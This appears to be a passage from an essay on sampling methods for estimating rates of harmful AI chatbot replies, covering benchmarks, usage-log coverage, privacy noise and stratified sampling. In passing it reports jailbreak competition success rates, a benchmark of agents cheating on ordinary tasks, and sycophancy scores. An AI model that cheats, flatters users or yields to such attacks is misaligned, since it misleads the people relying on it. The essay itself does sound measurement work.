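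OpenAI describes the conversations as "representative of production data" and also says it designed the set to be more challenging. Both can be true if "representative" refers to the form of the conversations, such as their length and language. The set cannot be representative in Neyman's sense, because harder conversations were more likely to be selected and OpenAI does not publish the selection probabilities. Without those probabilities, outsiders cannot work out how much traffic each conversation represents.

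OpenAI reports the 11 categories separately and gives no overall score, which avoids the problem of weighting them. A plain average would put ChatGPT agent's rate of unacceptable replies at 10%. That figure would describe a service where every conversation was hard and people raised threats, privacy and extremism equally often.

### An index of refusals and needless refusals

Combining several safety tests is an established practice. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) ran 24 models through five benchmarks covering six categories of risk. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes an overall score, the Safety Index, which it launched in *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026). The index has five parts. Four are adapted from public evaluations, and the fifth tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms that are almost universally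 condemned, and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests, so the index also measures how often models answer harmless ones. If $\rho$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $c$ the share of harmless requests that it answers, an ordinary weighted average of the two is

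$$S = w\rho + (1-w)c$$

Artificial Analysis calls its score a "refusal-weighted mean", meaning that refusing harmful requests counts for more, so $w$ is above one half.

The choice of $w$ can determine which model scores better. *FORTRESS* (2025), the benchmark behind one of the five parts, reports a risk score and an over-refusal score for each model, both out of 100 and both better when lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.1 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while OpenAI's o1 scored 21.7 and 5.2. Claude has the better weighted average only if risk gets more than about 69% of the weight.

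Setting the weight on risk, $w$, to match actual traffic would make a strange safety index. If one request in 100 were harmful and $w$ were therefore 1%, Claude and o1 would both score worse than DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest risk score, 78, but almost never refused a harmless request. Giving risk extra weight makes sense because answering a harmful request can do far more damage than refusing a harmless one. But $w$ then reflects a judgement about severity, so the score isn't a proportion of any population of requests.

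Adding harmless requests doesn't make the test set resemble real traffic either. In *FORTRESS*, each one is a benign version of a harmful prompt, so it looks much more like a harmful request than a typical request for a recipe or a cover letter does. Claude's over-refusal score of 21.8 applies to these prompts and doesn't mean that it refused a fifth of users' requests.

### What hard tests are good for

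These designs make sense for comparing models, finding failures or resisting attackers, because hard prompts are far more efficient than random traffic for all three. Suppose one model fails half as often as another in every kind of use. If they fail on 20% and 40% of a challenge set, testing each on 100 prompts gives a difference of more than three standard errors. In traffic like the invented week's, their harm rates would be 19.4 and 38.8 per 100,000, and equally strong evidence would take about 155,000 randomly sampled conversations per model.

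A well-chosen test can be even smaller. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates candidates. Using eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, the researchers found that about ten questions, chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to recover its full score on several of the benchmarks. Prompts that every model handles well don't help compare models, but they make up most real traffic.

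Hard tests are even more important when attackers are involved, because attackers choose prompts for their effect, regardless of how often ordinary users would send them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on public competitions in which people try to break a model's safeguards. In the November 2026 challenge, participants succeeded in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, an attacker would have about a 45% chance of at least one success in 200 tries, if each try were independent. A company worried about someone getting instructions for a weapon needs to know how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed, which it can't learn from the share of all conversations that involve weapons.

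To be a good test, an attack must succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones, not just succeed often. Kaur considers an attack that would succeed against an unsafe model with 90% probability and a safe one with 10%. If one attempt is unsuccessful, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If the unsafe model fails on one passive test prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on one in 2,000, getting the same evidence would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% against safe ones raises the odds only 1.5-fold when it is unsuccessful.

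Hard sets also catch failures that easier ones no longer reveal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) found that the new default model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on the Production Benchmarks for threatening hate and exploitative sexual content. Reviewers judged the sexual failures to be of low severity, and OpenAI said it would work on both categories. The company could act on these results without knowing how many users would see such replies.

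### How far the comparisons carry

A benchmark can find failures and test attacks without measuring a harm rate, but it is less reliable for ranking models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked 13 models under different combinations of prompts and scoring methods. One version of Google's Gemma was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more, and one fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine positions. Different benchmarks gave similar rankings on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. A buyer can therefore use one benchmark to rule out the worst models, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two average ones.

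There is some evidence that hard prompts and real traffic can agree on how much models improve over time. OpenAI tested GPT-5's default model for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages that could draw out bad responses, it scored 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In random samples of replies from early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. These results are close, but they cover only one behaviour, and OpenAI had trained the model against sycophancy on conversations that resembled real traffic. A fix that targeted only known hard prompts might not carry over to real use as well. Williams and colleagues found that challenge sets poorly predicted the actual rates in later traffic.

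Some publishers state the limits of their scores. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". MLCommons warns that AILuminate's prompts are artificial. It grades models mainly by comparing their violations with those of a reference system, and says that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk.

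Other descriptions overstate what the tests measure. Artificial Analysis wants its index to help people choose the most appropriate models for their use cases, but the index gives a hospital and a games company the same ranking, even though their users ask for very different things. Gray Swan describes one benchmark as measuring "How often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks", then explains on the next line of the page that the score is the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The scores of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen are useful for comparing the two models, but estimating how often either one cheats on ordinary tasks would require a sample of the tasks that people actually give it.

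In OpenAI's test of gender bias, a user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something creative, such as a fairy tale. OpenAI judged the test prompts to be an order of magnitude more challenging than normal traffic, so it divided the score by ten and presented the result as the difference it expected in typical use. Even if ten is the right divisor for one model, it may be wrong for the next. Suppose a model gives biased answers to 20% of the hard prompts and 2% of ordinary ones, and its developer then halves the rate for hard prompts without changing the rate for ordinary ones. Dividing the new score of 10% by ten gives 1%, but the rate for ordinary prompts is still 2%.

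## Usage logs as a sampling frame, and what privacy removes from them

A random sample of real conversations avoids the main problems of a benchmark, but an investigator can sample only from records that exist and that the developer is allowed to use. The list of those records is the sampling frame. Coverage is the share of the target population that the frame contains. Undercoverage means that part of that population is missing from the frame, and overcoverage means that the frame includes records from outside the population, such as employees' test conversations.

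A conversation missing from the frame has an inclusion probability of zero, so no design weight can correct for its absence. A telephone survey has the same problem with households that have no telephone.

### What OpenAI left out of its frame

Williams and colleagues limited their frame of ChatGPT traffic to conversations with "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, and to users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to a user's history, and traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. They also excluded conversations with file attachments because the research software couldn't process them. They describe their rates as most representative of "this filtered slice of production traffic".

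Whether an exclusion causes undercoverage depends on the target population. An estimate for the consumer version of ChatGPT can leave out Enterprise, Codex and the API because they are outside that product. Leaving out Temporary Chats, attachments or users who withhold their data causes undercoverage, because all of these are part of consumer use.

Of these, the missing Temporary Chats seem the most likely to make a harm rate too low, because people have reason to use them for subjects they want to keep private, such as sex, suicidal thoughts or plans to break the law. Some users may withhold their data from model improvement for the same reason. Others do so because of an employer's rule or a general dislike of data collection, and a lawyer protecting clients' secrets may have only harmless conversations. It is therefore hard to guess whether leaving out the users who withhold their data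 raises or lowers the estimated harm rate.

Excluding conversations with attachments can raise or lower the measured harm rate, depending on the harm. It probably lowers the measured rate of fabrication, because someone who uploads a contract or a set of test results gives the model more chances to misreport what the document contains. It may raise the measured rate of harassment or sexual content if people mostly upload files for work.

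Enterprise traffic matters when the target population is all use of OpenAI's models. Few people ask their employer's chatbot for sexual content, so a frame that excludes enterprise traffic probably overstates how common disallowed sexual content is. But office work gives a model many opportunities to falsely claim that it has finished a task, which is one of the 20 behaviours the study tracked. Business accounts can also attract serious misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes cases in which attackers stole or misappropriated business customers' credentials, and notes that these cases are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Some of Anthropic's customers have zero data retention, which means Anthropic does not keep their conversations and cannot sample them later. Its planned safeguards would store the data in cloud infrastructure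 that the customer controls, so Anthropic could not simply add the records to its frame.

API traffic could raise or lower a harm rate, since it includes both software that sorts invoices and companion apps for lonely people. Coding agents cause a different kind of harm, through actions such as deleting files, so a rate for chat replies is of little use in estimating it. Excluding employees is probably right for any estimate about the public, because staff who test a model often try to provoke bad replies, and their conversations would make the rate too high.

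### How a gap biases the rate of a rare harm

Let $c_1$ be the share of harmful conversations that are in the frame, and $c_0$ the share of harmless ones. If the true harm rate is $R$, the harm rate within the frame is

$$R_F = \frac{c_1 R}{c_1 R + c_0(1-R)} \approx \frac{c_1}{c_0}\,R$$

The approximation works for rare harms because almost all conversations in the denominator are harmless. Only the ratio $c_1/c_0$ matters. If harmful conversations are half as likely as harmless ones to be in the frame, the estimate will be about half the true rate.

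Suppose the frame for the invented week contains 80% of the harmless conversations and 40% of the harmful ones. It holds 15,520 harmful conversations among about 80 million, a rate of 19.4 per 100,000, while the true rate is 38.8. A random sample of a million conversations from this frame gives a typical 95% interval of 16.7 to 22.1. With ten million, the interval is 18.5 to 20.3, and grading all 80 million would give 19.4 exactly.

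A larger frame doesn't necessarily help either. If it contained 90% of the harmless conversations and 45% of the harmful ones, the result would still be 19.4 per 100,000. The missing tenth of the traffic would have 213 harmful conversations per 100,000, 11 times the rate in the frame. Evaluators couldn't detect this from the sample, because every sampled conversation comes from the other nine-tenths.

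The estimate can also be too high. If the missing traffic is mostly routine office work and harmful conversations are twice as likely as harmless ones to be in the frame, the estimate is about 78 per 100,000.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave the general form of this result in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). Let $I_i$ be 1 if conversation $i$ is in the frame and 0 if it is not, and let $f$ be the share of all conversations that are in the frame. The harm rate in the frame differs from the true rate by the covariance of $I$ and $y$, divided by $f$:

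$$R_F - R = \frac{\text{Cov}(I, y)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $I$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so substituting it gives Meng's identity:

$$R_F - R = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the frame and being harmful, which Meng treats as a measure of data quality. If chance alone decided which conversations entered the frame, $\rho$ would be zero on average. The middle factor measures data quantity. It is 0.5 when the frame holds 80% of the traffic and still 0.1 when it holds 99%. The last factor, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of $y$ across all conversations, which equals $\sqrt{R(1-R)}$. It reflects the difficulty of the problem, since an average is easy to estimate when every conversation is alike.

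For the invented week with the 80% frame, $\rho$ is −0.0197, the middle factor is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.0197. Their product is −0.000194, or −19.4 per 100,000.

Most researchers would dismiss a correlation of −0.02 as negligible. For a characteristic that half of all conversations share, it would be: the estimate would move from 50% to 49.5%. Dividing both sides of the identity by $R$ shows why it does so much more damage to a rare harm:

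$$\frac{R_F - R}{R} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-R}{R}}$$

The last factor is 1 when $R$ is 50% and about 51 in the invented week. It grows as the harm gets rarer, so a smaller correlation is enough to ruin the estimate.

The identity also shows that a huge but selective set of logs may estimate the harm rate no better than a small random sample. The 80 million conversations in the frame give an error of 19.4 per 100,000. A simple random sample of only about 10,300 conversations from all the traffic, about four of them harmful, would have a standard error of the same size.

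### Counting conversations that nobody reads

A developer can often count conversations that it is not allowed to grade. Billing and server records may show which product a conversation took place in, whether it was temporary and whether it had an attachment. The developer can use these counts to weight the harm rate in each stratum of the frame by that stratum's share of all traffic.

Suppose the frame holds 80% of ordinary conversations but only 40% of sensitive and flagged ones, and that conversations are missing at random within each stratum. The harm rate in the frame is then 24.5 per 100,000, and weighting the strata by their shares of all traffic restores the true rate of 38.8. If harmful conversations are instead half as likely as harmless ones to be in the frame within every stratum, the same weighting gives 19.7. Traffic counts can correct the mix of strata, but the weighted harm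 rate is accurate only if the missing conversations in each stratum are about as likely to be harmful as the ones in the frame.

A language model can read conversations and sort them by subject inside a protected system. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes one such system, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. A model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a description of each remaining cluster, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. Researchers see only the remaining descriptions and totals.

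On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known subjects, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at that rate a developer could sort the whole invented week for about $49,000. The developer could therefore afford to count subjects across all traffic, even if careful grading for harm is too expensive for more than a sample.

This kind of clustering is poorly suited to rare harms. At the invented week's harm rate, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 97 harmful ones. If these were divided evenly among three kinds of harm, each kind would have about 32 conversations, too few to form its own cluster if the minimum size were 50. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for identifying rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

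Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns against reading cluster sizes as harm rates, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters and the cluster descriptions tend to overstate problems. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is with fixed categories, where the model picks an answer from a list and the system counts the answers.

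The same system can produce very small percentages. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app were about elections or voting. Requests that violated its election policies made up about 0.002%. If that percentage refers to the full sample, it represents about five conversations, so about five wrong labels could double it or reduce it to zero.

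Anthropic uses a wider sampling frame for enforcement than for published research. The results in the Clio paper exclude business customers, but the company also runs Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations. For this work, it removes the minimum cluster sizes and lets authorised staff trace results to accounts. The enforcement frame still excludes some customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. However, a harm rate estimated from it would have less undercoverage than one from the research frame, and the company could publish the rate without publishing anything about individual accounts.

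Privacy measures also remove information from the records that stay in the frame. OpenAI stripped account-linked identifiers from conversations before analysing them. Unless an anonymous code still links each person's conversations, researchers cannot tell how harm clusters among users or what share of them it affects. Anthropic draws a fresh random sample for each outside study, partly so that nobody can identify people by combining studies. The fresh samples also prevent researchers from following the same users for a year to see how many come to harm.

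### Noisy counts and differential privacy

Hiding small groups does not always protect them. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so a reader can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration even if the system suppressed that category. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that a local copy of Clio could leak private details from synthetic medical chats, although Anthropic considers it impractical to attack its live system by planting conversations.

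Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, applied it to a system modelled on Clio. Let $M$ be the procedure that turns a set of conversations into published results, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two sets that differ by one conversation. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible results,

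$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding a conversation to the data can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5%, so someone who reads the results learns very little about whether that conversation was included. Urania's full guarantee also allows a small additional increase in that probability, written $\delta$.

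To publish a count under this rule, the developer can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. When one conversation can change the count by at most 1, the noise needs a scale of $1/\varepsilon$, and its standard deviation is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is about 14, whatever the size of the count. An error of 14 is less than a thousandth of a percent of the 1.9 million sensitive conversations in the invented week, but 28% of a stratum of 50 conversations. One published count in 20 for that stratum would fall outside the range from 20 to 80.

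The rule above protects one conversation, but a user may have many. To hide everything about a person who contributes up to 50 conversations, the developer has to multiply the noise by 50, which raises its standard deviation to 707. That is still only 0.04% of the sensitive stratum, but it would make a count of 50 meaningless.

For a fixed total $\varepsilon$, publishing more counts also means more noise in each if one conversation can affect several of them. Each conversation belongs to only one stratum, so every stratum's count can use the full $\varepsilon$. But one reply can be both hateful and violent, so the privacy losses from counting categories of harm add up. If a developer divides a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 equally among 20 categories, each count gets 0.005, and its noise has a standard deviation of 283.

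When estimating harm rates, this noise is easier to account for than missing records. It averages zero, so it adds no bias, and the developer can publish its standard deviation for readers to combine with the sampling error. Cutoffs are worse because they can remove a rare harm from the results entirely, as when Urania skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. A developer can avoid this by fixing the list of harms in advance and publishing a noisy count for each one, however small the count.

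### Bounds for the unseen part

When the developer knows how many conversations are missing, it can calculate how far their absence could change the result. Let $m$ be the missing share of all conversations and $R_U$ their unknown harm rate. Then

$$R = (1-m)R_F + m R_U$$

The harm rate in the missing traffic, $R_U$, could in principle be anything from 0 to 1. With 20% of the traffic missing and a rate of 19.4 per 100,000 in the frame, the true rate must be at least 15.5 per 100,000 but could be as high as about 20,000 per 100,000. Only the lower bound is informative, because the upper bound is far too high to be useful.

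A tighter upper bound requires an assumption about how much worse the missing conversations could be. The last two columns give the true harm rate per 100,000 for a frame rate of 19.4:

| Harm rate of missing conversations | If 5% are missing | If 20% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 18.4 | 15.5 |
| Same as in the frame | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| 3 times as high | 21.3 | 27.2 |
| 6 times as high | 24.3 | 38.8 |
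| 10 times as high | 28.1 | 54.3 |

If 20% of conversations are missing, a developer's claim that its harm rate is below 30 per 100,000 is still correct as long as the harm rate in the missing conversations is less than about 3.7 times the rate in the others. The developer could publish that limit so readers can judge whether the true ratio is likely to be below it. If an automatic filter runs on all traffic and flags the missing conversations three times as often as the others, three is a reasonable starting guess for the ratio. That guess would be too low if the filter misses a larger share of the harm in the missing conversations.

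The table also suggests that once a study has graded a million conversations, money is usually better spent on bringing more of the traffic into the frame than on grading another million. At that size, sampling error is about ±2.7 per 100,000. The estimate changes by 19.4 per 100,000 between the second and fourth rows when a fifth of the traffic is missing, and by 4.9 when a twentieth is missing.

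### Who can draw a sample

Almost no one except a model's developer can draw samples from its usage logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion to OpenAI's study, explains that labs usually cannot share private conversations with academics or safety organisations. Public collections such as WildChat are a partial substitute, but their conversations come from different users and a different period.

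Outsiders can test a chatbot with their own prompts, but the result is a benchmark score, however many replies they collect. Collecting the replies also has practical limits. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used an automated web browser to collect chatbot replies, and sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the services. At that pace, collecting 100,000 replies would take 83 days. The paper cautions that platforms' terms of service may restrict such automation even for research.

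In 2026, Anthropic tried a different arrangement, letting groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluation non-profit METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic ran the studies through its Insights system and gave the researchers only aggregated results. It could review their work for privacy, confidential information, dangerous detail and accuracy, but had no other say over the findings. The company believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI developer's own usage data.

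The studies covered consumer plans only. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the frame included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic also altered or withheld some clusters before sharing them, mainly those that described how users had got around its safeguards. These clusters held between 3.0% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. This matters little for a study of how people work with AI, but it could seriously affect an estimated harm rate, because 4.3% of traffic in the invented week would be about 110 times as many conversations as all the harmful ones combined.

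Mistakes in labelling are also harder to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's own staff usually refine their questions over weeks, but repeating the privacy review for each revision would have made the outside studies unworkable. The partners tested their questions on WildChat instead, and some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withdrew the results of one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model. Anthropic found that the pilot took a lot of time and resources, and has not yet decided whether the programme can expand.

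In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Such access could help reviewers see how a developer monitors its models, but estimating a harm rate also requires permission to sample users' conversations.

European law may eventually make some access compulsory. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the Act on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks, including risks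 to minors and to mental well-being. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, already uses this route to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Unvetted researchers get a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which would not include other people's private chats.

The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, so it is unclear whether it also covers the many conversations that never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If researchers could obtain only conversations with searches, their sampling frame would omit many of those in which people talk to the chatbot about their lives.

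An outside auditor could check a harm rate without reading any conversations. The auditor would need the rules that define the frame, counts of the traffic they exclude, and control over the random numbers that select the sample. It would also need to write the grader's instructions and test the grader on conversations with known labels. Anthropic drew the samples for its partners, who wrote their own questions. Letting an auditor supply the random numbers would reveal nothing about users and would prevent a developer from redrawing the sample until the harm rate looked better.

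## Sampling more where harm is likely and weighting back

A developer with a sampling frame still has to decide how many conversations to label from each stratum. In the invented week, grading 1,000 conversations from each stratum and weighting them back gave an unbiased estimate, but its standard error was 31.6 per 100,000 when the true rate was only 38.8. Dividing the same 3,000 labels differently among the strata can give a much more precise estimate.

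### Dividing the labels among strata

Let $W_k$ be stratum $k$'s share of all conversations, $n_k$ the number of conversations graded in it, and $\hat{r}_k$ the harm rate among those. The stratified estimator is the sum from the earlier example:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_k W_k\, \hat{r}_k$$

The developer knows each $W_k$ exactly from its traffic counts, so the only uncertainty is about the rates inside the strata. The samples from different strata are independent, which means their variances simply add up:

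$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) = \sum_k \frac{W_k^2\, \sigma_k^2}{n_k}, \qquad \sigma_k = \sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$$

Here $r_k$ is the true harm rate in stratum $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation within that stratum. The formula assumes that each sample is a small part of its stratum.

One more label in stratum $k$ lowers the variance by about $W_k^2\sigma_k^2/n_k^2$. If that gain is larger in one stratum than in another, the developer should move a label to where it does more good, and keep going until the gains are equal. They are equal when $n_k$ is proportional to $W_k\sigma_k$:

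$$n_k = n \times \frac{W_k\, \sigma_k}{\sum_j W_j\, \sigma_j}$$

This is Neyman allocation, which Neyman derived in the 1934 paper. In the invented week, $W_k\sigma_k$ is 0.0098 for the ordinary stratum, 0.0019 for the sensitive one and 0.0003 for the flagged one, so about 82% of the labels should go to ordinary conversations. If each stratum instead has 1,000 labels, one more ordinary label reduces the variance about 1,000 times as much as one more flagged label.

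The table compares five ways to allocate 3,000 labels. The last column shows how many labels each would need for a standard error equal to 10% of the true rate.

| How the labels are divided | Ordinary | Sensitive | Flagged | Harmful conversations found, on average | Standard error per 100,000 | Labels for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, no strata | about 2,940 | about 57 | about 3 | 1.2 | 36.0 | 258,000 |
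| By number of conversations | 2,940 | 57 | 3 | 1.2 | 35.4 | 250,000 |
| By number of harmful conversations | 758 | 1,469 | 773 | 92 | 36.0 | 258,000 |
| Equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 110 | 31.6 | 199,000 |
| Neyman allocation | 2,450 | 475 | 75 | 12.5 | 21.9 | 95,000 |

Matching the sample to the traffic's mix hardly helps, because a simple random sample already gets the mix roughly right. Nearly all of the gain comes from oversampling some parts of the traffic and undersampling others by the right amounts.

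Equal allocation finds almost nine times as many harmful conversations as Neyman allocation but gives a worse estimate of the harm rate. To estimate that rate, a team should grade mostly unflagged conversations, even though almost all of them will turn out to be harmless. Grading mostly flagged conversations is better if the team wants harmful examples to study.

Sampling each conversation in proportion to its risk means allocating labels to strata in proportion to the number of harmful conversations in each. It follows from the variance formula that this gives exactly the precision of a simple random sample, because it samples high-risk conversations too heavily. A flagged conversation is 1,000 times as likely to be harmful as an ordinary one, but Neyman allocation samples it at only about 30 times the rate, since the standard deviation of a rare event is roughly the square root of its probability.

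Neyman allocation requires the developer to know the harm rates it is trying to estimate. In practice, the developer uses last month's rates or a small pilot, and a bad guess increases the standard error only a little. Suppose the developer believes that one ordinary conversation in 100,000 is harmful, when the true rate is one in 10,000. It then grades about 1,760 ordinary conversations instead of 2,450, and the standard error rises from 21.9 to 24.2. The estimate remains unbiased because the weights depend on how many conversations the developer drew from each stratum, not on why it chose those numbers.

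### The stratum where nothing seems to happen

Even with Neyman allocation, the ordinary stratum accounts for 82% of the variance. Raising the number of labels there from 1,000 to 2,450 lowers the chance of finding no harm only from 90% to 78%, and it reduces the amount a single harmful case adds to the estimate from 98 to 40 per 100,000.

This also makes the developer's reported standard error unreliable. The true $r_k$ are unknown, so developers usually put the sample's own rates into the variance formula. When equal allocation yields no harmful cases in the ordinary stratum, that stratum's estimated variance is zero, and the reported standard error is typically about 6 per 100,000. When it yields one, the reported standard error is about 98 per 100,000, and the correct value of 31.6 almost never appears. Nine out of ten samples have no harmful cases in the ordinary stratum, and about two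 in five of the nominal 95% intervals from those samples lie entirely below the true rate.

A reported standard error may be small only because the developer graded too few ordinary conversations to find any harm in them. Grading more flagged conversations cannot fix this. Even if the developer graded all 100,000 conversations in the flagged stratum, the standard error under equal treatment of the other two strata would still be above 31 per 100,000.

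A filter that splits the ordinary stratum does help. Suppose a better filter picks out 4.9 million ordinary conversations, 5% of the stratum, that contain 80% of its harm. The developer makes these a fourth stratum and recalculates the Neyman allocation. The standard error with 3,000 labels drops from 21.9 to 15.4 per 100,000, and reaching a 10% error takes about 47,000 labels instead of 95,000. Splitting the strata again would help further, as long as the filter can still separate more dangerous conversations from less dangerous ones. At the limit of this splitting, each conversation has its own inclusion probability, set by a classifier's score.

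### A probability for each conversation

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator needs only the design weights $w_i$, not strata. If the developer decides on each conversation independently, selecting it with probability $\pi_i$, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\, y_i^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i:\, y_i = 1} (w_i - 1)$$

The second sum includes only harmful conversations, because a harmless one adds zero to the estimate whether or not it is sampled. Precision therefore depends on the weights of the harmful conversations. With the weights from equal allocation, the formula again gives 31.6 per 100,000.

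With a good classifier, most harmful conversations get a high inclusion probability and therefore a low weight. If $p_i$ is the probability that conversation $i$ is harmful given the classifier's output, the best inclusion probability is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. This is Neyman allocation with one conversation per stratum.

Because of the square root, weak signals also do little to reduce the number of labels needed. OpenAI had reasoning models look through past conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, and found that such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI used this signal to look for unknown problems, which is reasonable. But sampling those conversations more heavily could never save more than about 3% of the labels, whatever share of the traffic they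 make up. A useful sampling score has to separate conversations whose harm rates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

A strong classifier poses a different danger because it may be confidently wrong. Suppose it gives a harmful conversation in the invented week an inclusion probability of 1 in 50 million. The conversation will almost certainly not be sampled, but if it is, it counts as 50 million harmful conversations and raises the estimated harm rate to 50% or more.

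*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which audits language models that label online comments, protects against this in two ways. First, because its sampling model initially learns from a few hundred labels, the method pulls each prediction towards one half in proportion to the model's uncertainty. Second, it draws a fixed share $\delta$ of every batch uniformly at random. Each comment's inclusion probability is then at least $\delta$ times what it would be under uniform sampling, so the variance is at most about $1/\delta$ times the variance under uniform sampling.

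A developer who drew half of its 3,000 conversations at random and half by classifier score would thus have a worst-case standard error of 51 per 100,000, against 36 for a simple random sample. That is a modest loss of precision if the classifier is worthless, and if it is good, the developer keeps most of the benefit of sampling by score.

The auditor also draws the sample in four waves after a pilot, and refits the model after each wave on all the labels collected so far. The pilot labels cover different score levels and positions in the discussion, so that the first model is trained on examples from every part of the material. The auditor can change the sampling probabilities between waves as long as they are recorded for each wave.

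### Pinterest's daily sample

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues designed it to estimate each day's prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. It samples from all pins (Pinterest posts) viewed at least once that day, which can number in the tens of millions.

Pinterest's enforcement models have already given most pins a risk score $s_j$. A new pin without a score gets the day's median, which keeps it in the frame. The system combines the score with the pin's number of views, $C_j$, into a sampling priority:

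$$g_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how much views and risk matter. If $\gamma$ is zero, the system ignores the score. The small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that no pin has a priority of zero because of its score. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1 in production, so a pin with twice the views or about twice the score is twice as likely to be drawn. The probability that a given draw selects pin $j$ is its share of the total priority:

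$$p_j = \frac{g_j}{\sum_k g_k}$$

To draw a sample of $m$ pins without holding the whole list in memory, the computer takes a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1 for each pin, calculates $-\log(U_j)/g_j$, and keeps the $m$ pins with the smallest results. Pins with a higher priority $g_j$ tend to have smaller results, so the sample is more likely to include them. The computer needs to read the day's pins only once, and it stores only the $m$ pins with the smallest results so far.

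A language model then labels each sampled pin, with $Y_j = 1$ for a violation. Its mistakes need their own correction. The estimate of prevalence divides the weighted violating views by all the weighted views in the sample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_{i} C_i\, Y_i / p_i}{\sum_{i} C_i / p_i}$$

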